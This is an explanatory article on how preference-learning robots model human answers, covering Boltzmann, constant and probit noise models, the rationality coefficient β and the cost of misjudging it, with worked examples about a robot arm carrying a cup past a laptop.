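# How preference-learning robots model the person answering: choice noise, "about equal" answers and response times

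## How a robot learns a reward from comparison answers

In preference-based reward learning, a robot learns what a person wants by showing them examples of behaviour and asking which is better. From the answers, it estimates a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a score, and then plans the behaviour with the highest score. Engineers use comparisons because picking the better of two motions is much easier than demonstrating a motion or scoring it. Many people give poor demonstrations because an arm with seven joints is hard to steer, and hardly anyone can say how many points a given motion deserves.

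The method took its present form in robotics in 2017, when Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had a system generate pairs of driving manoeuvres and choose which pair to ask about. They tested it first in a driving simulation and then with real people. The basic method has changed little since. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) and *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) still use the same kind of reward and update, and both test them on a robot that carries coffee across a table with a laptop on it.

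### A cup, a laptop and two features

In its simplest form, that robot is an arm that carries a full cup across a desk, past an open laptop. A trajectory, written ξ, is the full sequence of states the arm passes through and actions it takes in one run. Nobody can score thousands of joint angles directly, so the designer picks a few features, which are numbers that sum up what a person might care about. The two features here are the cup's average speed and its average distance from the laptop, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Together they make up the feature vector Φ(ξ).

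The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = (weight on speed × speed) + (weight on distance × distance)

The reward weights w differ from person to person, and they are what the robot has to learn. A weight can be negative, as it would be on speed for somebody who worries about spills. The features themselves come from the designer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, take them as given, as most of this work does, and that is a real restriction: if the person minds how far the cup tilts and tilt is not among the features, no choice of w can express it. (Merker and colleagues do include it. Their coffee task has four relevant features, one of them how upright the cup stays.)

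Doubling both weights doubles every reward without changing any preference. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) therefore limits the weight vector to a length of at most 1. The length does matter when the chance of a wrong answer depends on how far apart the two rewards are.

Suppose the arm can do three things. Trajectory A is fast and close to the laptop, with features (0.9, 0.2). Trajectory B is slow and takes a wide berth, (0.4, 0.8). Trajectory C is as fast as A but swings out further, (0.9, 0.5). Three imaginary people would score them like this:

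| Person | Weights (speed, distance) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.92 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Careful | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

### From one answer to a new belief

A preference query shows the person two trajectories, sometimes more, and asks which is better. If the robot shows A and B, only the difference between their features matters. That difference is (0.5, −0.6) because A is faster by 0.5 and nearer the laptop by 0.6. Multiplying it by a person's weights gives the reward gap. For the balanced person, the gap is 0.30 − 0.48 = −0.18, so B is better by 0.18. For the hasty person, A is better by 0.31.

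If people never slipped, each answer would cut the space of possible weights in two and let the robot throw one part away. Even then learning would be slow, because an answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information. And people do slip. They misjudge a motion on a screen, or care about something the features leave out. So the robot throws nothing away for good. It keeps a belief, a probability for every possible w, and shifts it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

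P(w | answer, query) ∝ P(answer | query, w) × P(w)

P(w) is the prior, the robot's belief about the weights w before the question. P(answer | query, w) is the probability that a person with weights w would give this answer. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next question.

The robot starts by giving each of the three people in the table, the only candidates, a probability of one third. It also assumes that a person picks the option they truly prefer nine times out of ten. The person answers "B". A hasty person would give this answer with probability 0.1, and a balanced or careful person with probability 0.9. Multiplying each of these by one third and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives about 5% for hasty, 47% for balanced and 47% for careful.

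The first answer nearly rules out the hasty person but doesn't separate the other two, who both prefer B in that pair. To tell them apart, the robot needs to ask about a pair on which they disagree, such as C and B. If the person picks C, the same arithmetic gives 9% hasty, 82% balanced and 9% careful. The probability of the hasty candidate rises slightly because a hasty person would also pick C.

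Real systems work the same way, except that w can take any value within its limits and no simple formula describes the belief. Biyik and colleagues represent the belief with 1,000 sample weight vectors, which they draw with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time among the more probable weights. After the last answer, the robot uses the average of the belief as its estimate of w. The prior can be flat, as in Tung and colleagues' experiments, or come from a few demonstrations the person gives first.

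### The two jobs of the response model

The choice of features and the prior reflect assumptions about what people may want. The response model, P(answer | query, w), contains all the robot's assumptions about how a person gets from wanting to answering. The "nine times out of ten" in the example was a response model. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) use the same type in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, with a fixed chance of a correct answer however similar the two options are. The Boltzmann model is far more common. In it, the odds of choosing an option grow exponentially with its reward, so errors are more likely when the two options have similar rewards.

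The choice of response model matters because it determines how the robot interprets an answer. If the robot assumes that people slip more often when the gap is small, the probabilities for the first question, A against B, change. The careful person, for whom B is better by 0.44, now says "B" with probability 0.95. The balanced person, with a gap of 0.18, says it with probability 0.7, and the hasty person still with 0.1. When the person answers "B" as before, the robot's belief moves to 6% hasty, 40% balanced and 54% careful, which differs from the earlier result only because the assumption about slips has changed.

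The robot also uses the response model to choose its next question. It predicts the possible answers with the model and works out how far each would shift its belief. The usual score for a question is the information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about w. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate and asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range of speeds in half, but no human can answer it. With a fixed error rate of one in ten, the robot would rate this question as highly as any other even split, whereas with a model that predicts more errors on close calls, it would give the question almost no value.

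Merker and colleagues' robot uses its response model both to interpret answers and to choose questions. Before a query, the robot may tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on that one. Its response model then sets the influence of all the other features on the answer to zero. After the answer, the robot updates only the weight on the named feature. When choosing the next pair, it avoids trajectories that agree on that feature, because under its model the answer would provide no information. If the person judges the whole motion anyway, the robot misinterprets the answer and chooses the next question using a wrong model of the person. Bıyık and colleagues likewise describe their own method as limited by the accuracy of its model of the human.

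### Alignment and regret

To say whether any of this works, researchers need a score for the learned weights, and two are standard. Alignment compares the learned weights w′ with the true ones w by the cosine of the angle between them:

alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖)

It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Regret ignores the weights and looks at the behaviour. Let the robot plan its best trajectory ξ′ by the learned weights, let ξ* be the best one by the true weights, and score both by the true weights:

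regret = R(ξ*) − R(ξ′)

Some authors report the ratio of the two rewards instead of the difference.

The two scores can rank robots in opposite orders, as the cup example shows. Suppose the person has the balanced weights, which make C the best trajectory. A robot that settles on the careful weights has an alignment of 0.94, but it chooses B and the person loses 0.06. A robot that settles on the hasty weights has an alignment of only 0.80, yet it chooses C and the person loses nothing. Wilde and colleagues prefer to judge the path the robot takes, because different weights often lead to the same best behaviour. When they drew 3,000 random weight vectors in their driving example, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, while the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values.

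Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) studied this mismatch in *Do we use the Right Measure?*. They proved that the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large even when the alignment is arbitrarily close to, but below, 1. Because this is a worst case, they also measured typical cases, using random weights on a navigation task, a simulated car and a drink-serving arm. The average correlation between alignment and the share of the possible reward that the robot collected was 0.41, 0.45 and 0.45, respectively.

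Regret also has a flaw, because it measures performance on only one task. In a small path-planning example, Wilde and Alonso-Mora compared two estimates with the same alignment, 0.98. The first had a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52, but when they moved the goal, the figures became 0.17 and 0. Estimates with equal alignment can therefore perform differently, and the one that does better on one task can do worse on another. Regret over several test tasks is the most informative of these options.

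### Why most of the respondents are simulated

Both scores need the true weights, which no real person can supply, so most experiments use simulated people. The experimenter draws a weight vector at random, has a program answer the robot's queries using those weights and a response model, and then checks how close the robot came. Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 vectors in their 2019 simulations. Tung and colleagues drew 1,000, grouped them, and kept 10 that differ clearly from one another.

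Simulated people cost less than human participants and never tire, but they answer by a formula, very often the same one the robot assumes. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, the respondent attends to exactly the features that the robot's model predicts. Such an experiment can show that a method learns quickly when its response model is right, but it cannot reveal misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and how people actually answer. Wilde and colleagues did better on this point, because their robot assumed a fixed error rate while their simulated users made more mistakes on similar options. The robot still learned well.

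In practice, this matters more on some tasks than others. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares preferences from a scripted teacher with preferences from humans on seven simulated locomotion and manipulation datasets. With human preferences, the average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5, but the score on one walking task dropped from 108.1 to 90.8, and the score on a hopping task rose slightly.

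Real participants' true weights are unknown, so researchers have tested what the robot learns in three other ways. The first is to give people a preference. Tung and colleagues told their 25 participants that the robot should avoid passing over electronics, then scored the result against weights the researchers had chosen to match that instruction. Merker and colleagues gave 12 participants four objectives. This gives the experimenter something to measure against, but the participants are acting on somebody else's wishes, and an instruction in words cannot fix the exact ratio between two weights. The second way is to ask participants at the end which result they prefer. Bıyık and colleagues showed participants two trajectories, each planned from the weights learned by one of two competing methods, and asked which suited them better. The third is to hold back some of a person's answers and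 see how well the learned belief predicts them. This needs no true weights, but a good score shows only that the robot can predict choices on queries like those held back.

### What the designer has to decide

Before the arm asks its first question, its designer has to decide whether the person answering may say that two trajectories are about equal, and whether they can say how strongly they prefer one. Bıyık's dissertation, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), covers several forms of answer, from plain pairs to rankings and scaled comparisons. The designer also needs a rule for picking questions that a person can judge, and may want the robot to time the answers, since a slow answer may mean the choice was close. All of these decisions build on a more basic one about noise, which is how the chance of a wrong answer depends on the reward gap and how high that chance is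 overall.

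## The Boltzmann model of a noisy answer

People slip more often when two options are close in value, and the Boltzmann model puts this into one formula. When a query shows trajectories A and B, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options, calculated with the person's own weights. The rationality coefficient β ≥ 0 sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 both exponentials equal 1, so the person picks at random. As β grows, the larger exponential increasingly outweighs the smaller one, and in the limit the person always picks the better option.

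Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βR(A)) gives a more useful form:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the logistic function applied to β times the reward gap. The function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 points to every trajectory's reward would not change the probability of any answer. The odds of choosing A over B equal exp(β × gap), so each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds by the same factor.

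The better option then wins this often:

| Reward gap | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 95.3% | over 99.99% |

For the arm carrying a cup past a laptop, β = 5 means the careful person picks the slow, wide trajectory B over the fast, close trajectory A 90% of the time. The balanced person picks B 71% of the time, and the hasty person 17%.

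The percentages in the table also show how much the robot learns from an answer. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely, that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1. If the person answers "A", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 55% at β = 0.2, to 73% at β = 1 and to 99.3% at β = 5. These match the row for a gap of 1 because the likelihoods of "A" under the two hypotheses add up to 1. Each "A" multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by exp(β), and each "B" divides them by it. To be 99% sure of the first hypothesis, the robot needs 23 more "A"s than "B"s at β = 0.2, five more at β = 1, and a single "A" at β = 5.

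To speed up sampling, Biyik and colleagues replace the logistic curve in the update with min(1, exp(gap)), where the gap is positive if a weight vector agrees with the answer. The belief shifts exactly as before between two hypotheses with equal and opposite gaps. But every weight vector that agrees with the answer gets the same likelihood of 1, so the answer "B" no longer shifts belief from the balanced person to the careful one.

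### Where the formula comes from

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents the standard derivation, which assumes a person who always picks what looks best but doesn't see rewards exactly. The person's perception adds a random error ε to each option's value βR, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Economists call this a random utility model. The resulting formula depends on the distribution of the errors.

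The Boltzmann formula comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, in which the chance that an error is at most x equals exp(−exp(−x)). Write g for β(R(A) − R(B)). The person picks A when ε_B is smaller than g + ε_A. If ε_A happens to equal x, the chance of that is exp(−exp(−(g + x))). Averaging over all values of x, weighted by the Gumbel density exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)), and substituting t = exp(−x) gives

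P(A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + exp(−g))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

which is the logistic form. The derivation also gives β a concrete meaning. In units of reward, the error on each trajectory has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. That is 6.4 points at β = 0.2, 1.28 points at β = 1 and 0.26 points at β = 5. (Models of response times read β differently, as partly a matter of how cautiously a person decides.)

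The formula goes by several names. Bradley and Terry published it for paired comparisons in 1952, and most work on learning from preferences still calls it the Bradley-Terry model. In 1959 Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what other options are available. *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths* (Duffy and Smith, 2023) credits McFadden (1974) and Yellott (1977) with the link between Gumbel errors and Luce's rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes that the formula resembles the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

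Luce's axiom does little harm when a query has two trajectories, but it can cause problems when there are three. Suppose a person finds A and B equally good, and the robot adds a near-copy of A. The model now gives each option a probability of one third, so the chance of an A-like answer rises from a half to two thirds, although the person has no new reason to like A. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a fix by Bobu and co-workers, which assumes that the person first chooses a kind of trajectory and then chooses among similar ones. In Bobu and co-workers' experiments, this model described human choices better than the plain Boltzmann formula.

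None of this shows that human errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that much of the model's appeal is convenience, since the formula and its gradient have simple closed forms. They also report a justification by Jeon and co-workers that doesn't require Gumbel errors. If we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward, the Boltzmann distribution adds the fewest further assumptions.

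### Only β times the reward scale counts

Nobody can observe β by itself, because multiplying all the reward weights by 5 and dividing β by 5 leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. In the table, for example, a gap of 0.1 at β = 5 and a gap of 0.5 at β = 1 both give 62.2%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a temperature T, which is 1/β, and gives the example of doubling it. This has the same effect as halving every gap, so a pair that people judged correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%, as the odds fall from 9 to 1 to their square root, 3 to 1.

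To interpret a value of β, one therefore needs to know how widely the rewards spread. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) states its result in terms of the noise level divided by the spread of the rewards. Notation varies between papers. That paper uses β for the noise itself, so a larger β means worse answers, while others write α or use 1/β. In its simulations, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) tunes β until about 95% of the simulated answers agree with the reward. Unlike β, this percentage can be compared between tasks.

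Whether β matters to the designer depends on whether the reward's scale can change. Christiano and colleagues learn the reward with a neural network, whose outputs can be as large as needed to fit the data. The more reliably people answer, the larger the differences in reward the network learns. The reward's scale therefore accounts for β, and the behaviour that scores highest stays the same. In a footnote to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) drop the temperature for this reason. They add that it matters when the training objective includes terms besides the fit to the answers, since rescaling the reward may affect those terms.

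Many robots cap the length of the weight vector at 1, as Biyik and colleagues do, so the reward can't be scaled up without limit. This limits how reliable a person can appear to be. In the cup example, the features of A and B differ by (0.5, −0.6), a vector of length 0.78, so the rewards of the two cups can differ by at most 0.78. At β = 1, the predicted chance that a person picks their favourite is therefore at most 69%, however strongly they feel. At β = 5, the limit is 98%. An informative prior has a similar effect. If the robot already expects weights of a certain size, they can't be rescaled freely to fit the data, so the assumed β changes what the robot learns.

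Yet many papers leave β out of the formula, which fixes it at 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) list several in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, including Christiano and colleagues', and note that others choose a fixed value by rule of thumb. Fixing β is mostly harmless with a neural network, but with weights of fixed length, the choice of units for the features implicitly sets the noise level.

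In their 2019 simulations, Bıyık and colleagues leave out β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. They draw weights of length 1 and rescale each feature to have a variance of 1 under random actions. If the features are independent, the gap between two random trajectories then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the model predicts that a person facing a gap of that size picks the better trajectory 80% of the time. The cup's features run only from 0 to 1, so with β = 1 the model predicts that even a careful person picks B over A just 61% of the time. Changing a feature from metres to centimetres would also change the assumed reliability. Bıyık and colleagues suggest learning β along with the weights, partly because it makes the features easier to design.

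### What the model takes for granted about people

The strongest assumption is that errors depend only on the reward gap. It holds up well where people judge a single quantity. Duffy and Smith showed people 60 pairs of lines, one line at a time, asked them to choose the longer, and paid them by the length of the line they chose. Each person judged every pair twice, once for up to $10 and once for up to $20. The lines in a pair differed by between half a millimetre and 1.9 centimetres, and accuracy rose gradually with the difference. Higher pay made people look longer and more often but did not make their choices more accurate, so the noise was not just a lack of effort.

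If choices depend only on gaps in value, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, because the gaps add up. Duffy and Smith also tested this prediction, and it held in 54 of 56 triples. In *The gradual nature of economic errors*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022) also found that mistakes in economic choices with objectively correct answers became steadily more common as the options' expected values got closer.

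The assumption looks weaker when options differ in several ways at once, as robot trajectories usually do. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) studied choices between goods with several attributes, between lotteries and between payments at different dates, and measured how much each choice forces people to weigh advantages against disadvantages. When people faced the same problem twice, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on problems with the strongest trade-offs than on those with the weakest. Closeness in value could not fully explain this difference. In their model, the ease of a comparison depends on the value gap divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options are.

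In the cup example, trajectory C is as fast as A and further from the laptop, so anyone who cares about the laptop sees at once that C is better. Comparing A with B means trading speed against distance. For the balanced person the two gaps are similar, 0.24 and 0.18, and at β = 5 the Boltzmann model predicts 77% and 71% correct answers. If dissimilarity is the sum of the weighted differences in each feature, Shubatt and Yang's ratio is 1 for A and C but only 0.23 for A and B. On their account, comparing A with B should be much harder than the gap alone suggests. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues go further, concluding from their own experiment that the usual practice of adding noise to a difference in value is inappropriate for individual decision experiments. None of these studies tested robot motions, but a robot must ask about trade-offs to learn the weights, and the Boltzmann model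 is least secure for such questions.

When clips are short, people may not compare them by the sum of rewards within each one. For example, a car about to hit a wall has not yet lost any reward. Knox and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with a measure of how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour, and kept the Boltzmann formula. On 1,812 human answers about a delivery van in a grid world, the average prediction loss was 0.573 with their measure, 0.620 with the usual sum and 0.693 for random guessing. The two versions are equivalent for complete trajectories with the same start and predictable outcomes, so the choice between them matters more for clips than for whole runs of a robot arm.

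The robot also treats the answers as independent, given the weights, so it multiplies their likelihoods. If it asks the same question three times and gets the same answer, it counts three pieces of evidence, even if the person was just repeating themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues collect reasons for doubt from psychology. People tire, they anchor on examples they have already seen, and some form their preferences while answering.

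Finally, the model uses one β for every question. Ghosal and colleagues object to this mainly where a robot mixes comparisons with demonstrations, which are harder to give. Even among comparisons alone, β may vary from person to person and from question to question. No value of β can describe a bias, because a biased person may consistently prefer the worse option, while the model predicts that the better one is chosen more than half the time whenever β is above zero. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses this by varying β across answers, so that those a bias has probably distorted count for less.

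### Constant errors and normal errors

A simpler model ignores the size of the gap. The answer flips with a fixed probability ε:

P(A) = 1 − ε if R(A) > R(B), and ε if R(A) < R(B)

With ε = 0.1, any answer shifts the odds between two hypotheses that disagree about it by a factor of 9, whether the reward gap is 0.01 or 10. This is convenient because rescaling the reward changes nothing and the designer can read ε as an error rate. Wilde and colleagues' robot used this model successfully. However, it conflicts with the measurements of Duffy and Smith, and of Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, who found that people's error rates on close calls change gradually with the gap. The model would suit slips that have nothing to do with the trajectories, such as pressing the wrong button or looking away.

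Mistaking one kind of error for the other can make learning worse. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) corrupted 10% to 40% of a scripted teacher's answers in simulated control tasks. In some versions, the errors fell on pairs of similar trajectories or on pairs with close predicted rewards. A leading method for filtering out uniformly random errors did much worse in some of these settings, and learners with no filter beat it in most of them.

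Real people probably make both kinds of error. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark whose simulated teachers have both a β and a flip probability. They tested the two separately, with β = 1 in one teacher and ε = 0.1 in another, and the two learning algorithms they tried often did poorly with either. Christiano and colleagues combine them in the robot's own response model, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time:

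P(A) = 0.9 × (Boltzmann probability) + 0.05

The model assumes that 10% of answers are random, on the grounds that human raters keep making some mistakes even when the difference in reward is extreme. Half of these random answers are right by luck, so the error rate levels off at 5%.

This floor limits the effect of a slip on an easy question. Under the plain Boltzmann model with β = 5, a single answer on a gap of 3 carries odds of about 3.3 million to 1. If the person pressed the wrong button, the robot would need a lot of later evidence to recover. With the floor, no answer can carry odds of more than 19 to 1, and one correct answer to a similar question cancels the mistake.

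Knox and colleagues' data provide little evidence about whether a floor is needed for unfiltered respondents. When they added a constant chance of a random answer to each of their models, the prediction loss did not change in the third decimal place. But they had already removed everyone who ever preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, by far the worst outcome in the game. Of the 85 people who had passed a test of understanding, 35 made that choice at least once in their 40 to 50 questions. A floor would explain exactly these errors, so the 35 exclusions suggest that it is a sensible precaution.

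The remaining alternative, the probit model, keeps gradual errors but draws them from a normal distribution. It goes back to Thurstone in 1927. If the error on each trajectory's reward has standard deviation s, then

P(A) = N((R(A) − R(B)) / (s√2))

where N is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below the given number. Robotics researchers have used it too, sometimes with rewards that they model as Gaussian processes. With s matched so that the two curves lie as close together as possible, the models predict the following error rates:

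| β × gap | Boltzmann | Probit | Constant, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 38.4% | 10% | 39.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% | 10% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.9% | 10% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.17% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.005% | practically 0 | 10% | 5.0% |

A designer can tell most of these models apart by plotting the error rate against the gap. A flat line suggests constant errors, a steady fall towards zero suggests Boltzmann or probit, and a fall that levels off suggests a mixture. Boltzmann and probit error rates differ by less than one percentage point at every gap, and the difference lies in how fast errors disappear on easy questions. Duffy and Smith used a method that identified the true distribution 92% to 97% of the time on simulated data, and found that Gumbel errors fitted their line judgments better than normal ones. This favours Boltzmann,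 at least for judgments of length.

The choice between the Boltzmann and probit models hardly matters for a robot with a few dozen answers. In 1,000 answers at β × gap = 5, the Boltzmann model predicts about seven errors and the probit model about two. A person who presses the wrong button once in 200 answers would add about five errors to either count, as many as the difference between the models. Deciding whether to include a floor on the error rate therefore matters more than choosing between the two curves.

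## What happens when the assumed noise level is wrong

A robot that underestimates the noise in a person's answers can become almost certain of the wrong reward after a few questions. Suppose again that the robot starts out considering it equally likely that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1. A is actually better, but the person answers with β = 0.5, so each answer has only a 62% chance of being right. If the robot asks three times, exactly two answers are wrong in 27% of runs and all three are wrong in 5%, so most of the answers favor B in 32% of runs.

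A robot that assumes β = 5 multiplies the odds by 148 with each answer. After two wrong answers and a right one, the right answer cancels one wrong answer, and the other leaves the robot 99.3% sure of B. After three wrong answers, it is even more sure. A robot that assumes the correct value, 0.5, is 62% sure of B after two wrong answers and a right one, and 82% sure after three wrong answers.

Both robots favour the same hypothesis at the end of every run, because the two gaps are equal and opposite and the majority of answers therefore decides, whatever β is. Only their confidence differs. The robot with the correct β ends each run with a confidence of either 62% or 82%, and over many runs it is right that often. The other always ends with at least 99.3% but is right in 68% of runs. If the answers are right, wrong and wrong, in that order, its belief moves from 99.3% for A to an even split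 and then to 99.3% for B. A designer who sees a belief jump between near-certainties like this should suspect that β is too high.

Misplaced confidence does harm when the robot acts on it, for example in deciding whether to keep asking questions. Suppose the robot stops when it is 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1). If it assumes a β of 5, one answer is enough. If it assumes a β of 0.5, it needs six more answers favoring one hypothesis than the other, since exp(0.5 × 6) is about 20.

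| Person's β | Assumed β | Average number of answers | How often the robot is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 22 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 62% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | over 99.99% |

If the robot overestimates β here, its error rate is 38%, although its model predicts less than 1%. Underestimating β by the same factor adds five questions.

### Is it safer to assume too much noise?

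Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side. They support this with three propositions, which hold under different conditions.

The most solid result is that when a person picks an option that is worse by their own reward, the likelihood of that true reward is at most exp(−β × gap), where the gap is how much worse the option is. This follows from the Boltzmann formula, whose denominator includes the exponential term for the better option. For a gap of 1, the bound is 0.61 at β = 0.5 and 0.0067 at β = 5. A robot that assumes a high β therefore treats a single mistake as nearly conclusive evidence against the person's true reward.

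Another proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. The proof starts from a uniform prior and compares the two extremes. At β = 0 an answer changes nothing, and as β goes to infinity the robot rules out every reward under which the answer would be a mistake. Between the extremes, confidence doesn't always rise with β. Suppose the person must be either the balanced or the careful one from the cup example, and chooses B over A. The belief is 50:50 at β = 0 and 44:56 at β = 5. It returns to 50:50 in the limit because both people prefer B.

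Even if a person never errs, their true reward isn't always a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that no other reward makes the observed answers more probable. A rival reward that predicts a larger gap in the same direction makes those answers more probable than the true reward does. In their remaining proposition, Ghosal and colleagues argue that the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β, to show that a low β is harmless when people answer well. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, so the result doesn't hold in general, though it does hold for the two hypotheses above, whose gaps are the same size.

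In the cup example, a balanced person who never errs picks B over A and C over B. Only the balanced weights agree with both answers. At β = 5, the likelihood of the two answers is 0.41 for the balanced weights, 0.29 for the careful ones and 0.15 for the hasty ones, so the robot correctly favors the balanced weights. At β = 1, the careful weights have a slightly higher likelihood than the balanced ones, 0.2812 to 0.2806. This happens because the logistic curve is nearly straight at low β, so the robot in effect adds up the gaps between the options. Under the careful weights, B beats A by 0.44 and C loses to B by 0.15, for a total of 0.29. Under the balanced weights, the gaps are 0.18 and 0.06, for a total of 0.24. Asking the same two questions again would strengthen the mistake. The mistake disappears if the questions vary the features evenly in all directions, but a handful of questions rarely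 does this.

A low β also has drawbacks when nothing goes wrong. Take a person with β = 1 and a robot that again stops asking at 95% confidence. With the correct value, the robot asks about 6 questions and is right 95% of the time. If it assumes 0.5, it asks about 13 and is right 99.8% of the time. If it assumes 2, it asks about 3 and is right 88% of the time. For a robot near people or fragile objects, asking seven more questions is usually better than raising the error rate from 5% to 12%. When the number of questions is fixed and small, a low β leaves the robot's belief close to the prior, and at β = 0 the robot learns nothing. Erring low is therefore sound advice for moderate errors, but it doesn't justify picking a tiny β to be safe.

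### Default, fitted and correct values of β

Ghosal and colleagues tested their advice on a 10 × 10 grid of tiles in four colours. The reward gives each colour a weight, and the four weights form a vector of length 1. The robot keeps a belief over 1,000 such vectors and learns from five pieces of feedback. They compared three robots. The default robot assumes β = 1, the fitted robot first estimates β from answers about rewards it already knows, and the oracle robot has the correct value. They measured normalized regret, where 0 means the robot does as well as it would if it knew the true reward and 1 means it does no better than random movement.

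With simulated Boltzmann people, the default robot did much worse than the other two when the people were very noisy, and the fitted robot nearly matched the oracle. When the people were more reliable than the default assumed, the default robot's regret was about as low as the oracle's, although its learned weights were further from the true ones. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to errors in the weights that don't change the best behaviour. If so, the errors are harmless in the current task, but they can matter when the robot moves to a new one, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora's path-planning example showed.

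Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with three kinds of bias. Myopic people discount later rewards, extremal people judge by the most intense moments, and optimistic people overrate the chance of good outcomes. In each case the simulated person demonstrated a path through the grid. Fitting β lowered regret for the myopic and extremal people, though often not as far as a perfect model of the bias did. For a person with both biases at medium strength, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted value and 0.05 with the perfect model. When the robot learned from myopic people, a default β of 0.5 narrowed the gap between the default and fitted robots, and a default of 5 widened it.

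Fitting β didn't help when people were optimistic. The best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward function to another, so a value estimated on known rewards didn't carry over to the unknown one. Strong optimism also produced behaviour that a Boltzmann person wouldn't show under any reward, so all the candidate rewards fitted about equally badly and the robot couldn't identify the true one. Extreme myopia caused a similar failure, but there the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour well with many different rewards, so a good fit didn't guarantee that the robot had found the right one.

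These results are less relevant to comparisons. Optimism about what will happen has no effect on someone who compares two finished trajectories. Of the three biases, Ghosal and colleagues tested only myopia on comparisons. Fitting β helped there too, but even the robot with the perfect model recovered the reward over a narrower range of myopia than from demonstrations.

A wrong β can also lead the robot to ask for the wrong type of feedback, because the robot uses β to predict how much it will learn from each type (the information gain). To separate this effect from the effect on interpretation, Ghosal and colleagues gave robots the correct β for choosing feedback, for interpreting it, for both or for neither. The robots could ask for comparisons, demonstrations or emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot at a chosen moment. In one test, the simulated people were excellent at comparisons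 (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). The correct β mattered a great deal for choosing, because a robot asks for comparisons only if it rates them as reliable. Interpreting those comparisons with β = 1 only gave them too little weight. In another test, the robot assumed β = 10 for everything, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The β used for interpretation mattered more in this test, because the robot correctly asked mostly for demonstrations but then gave them too much weight.

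In the user study, seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, which were shown on screen. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. Comparing was easy because people had unlimited time and could see a trace of each path and a count of its steps on each colour. For each reward function, the researchers estimated β from the person's feedback on the other four and compared the result with β = 1.

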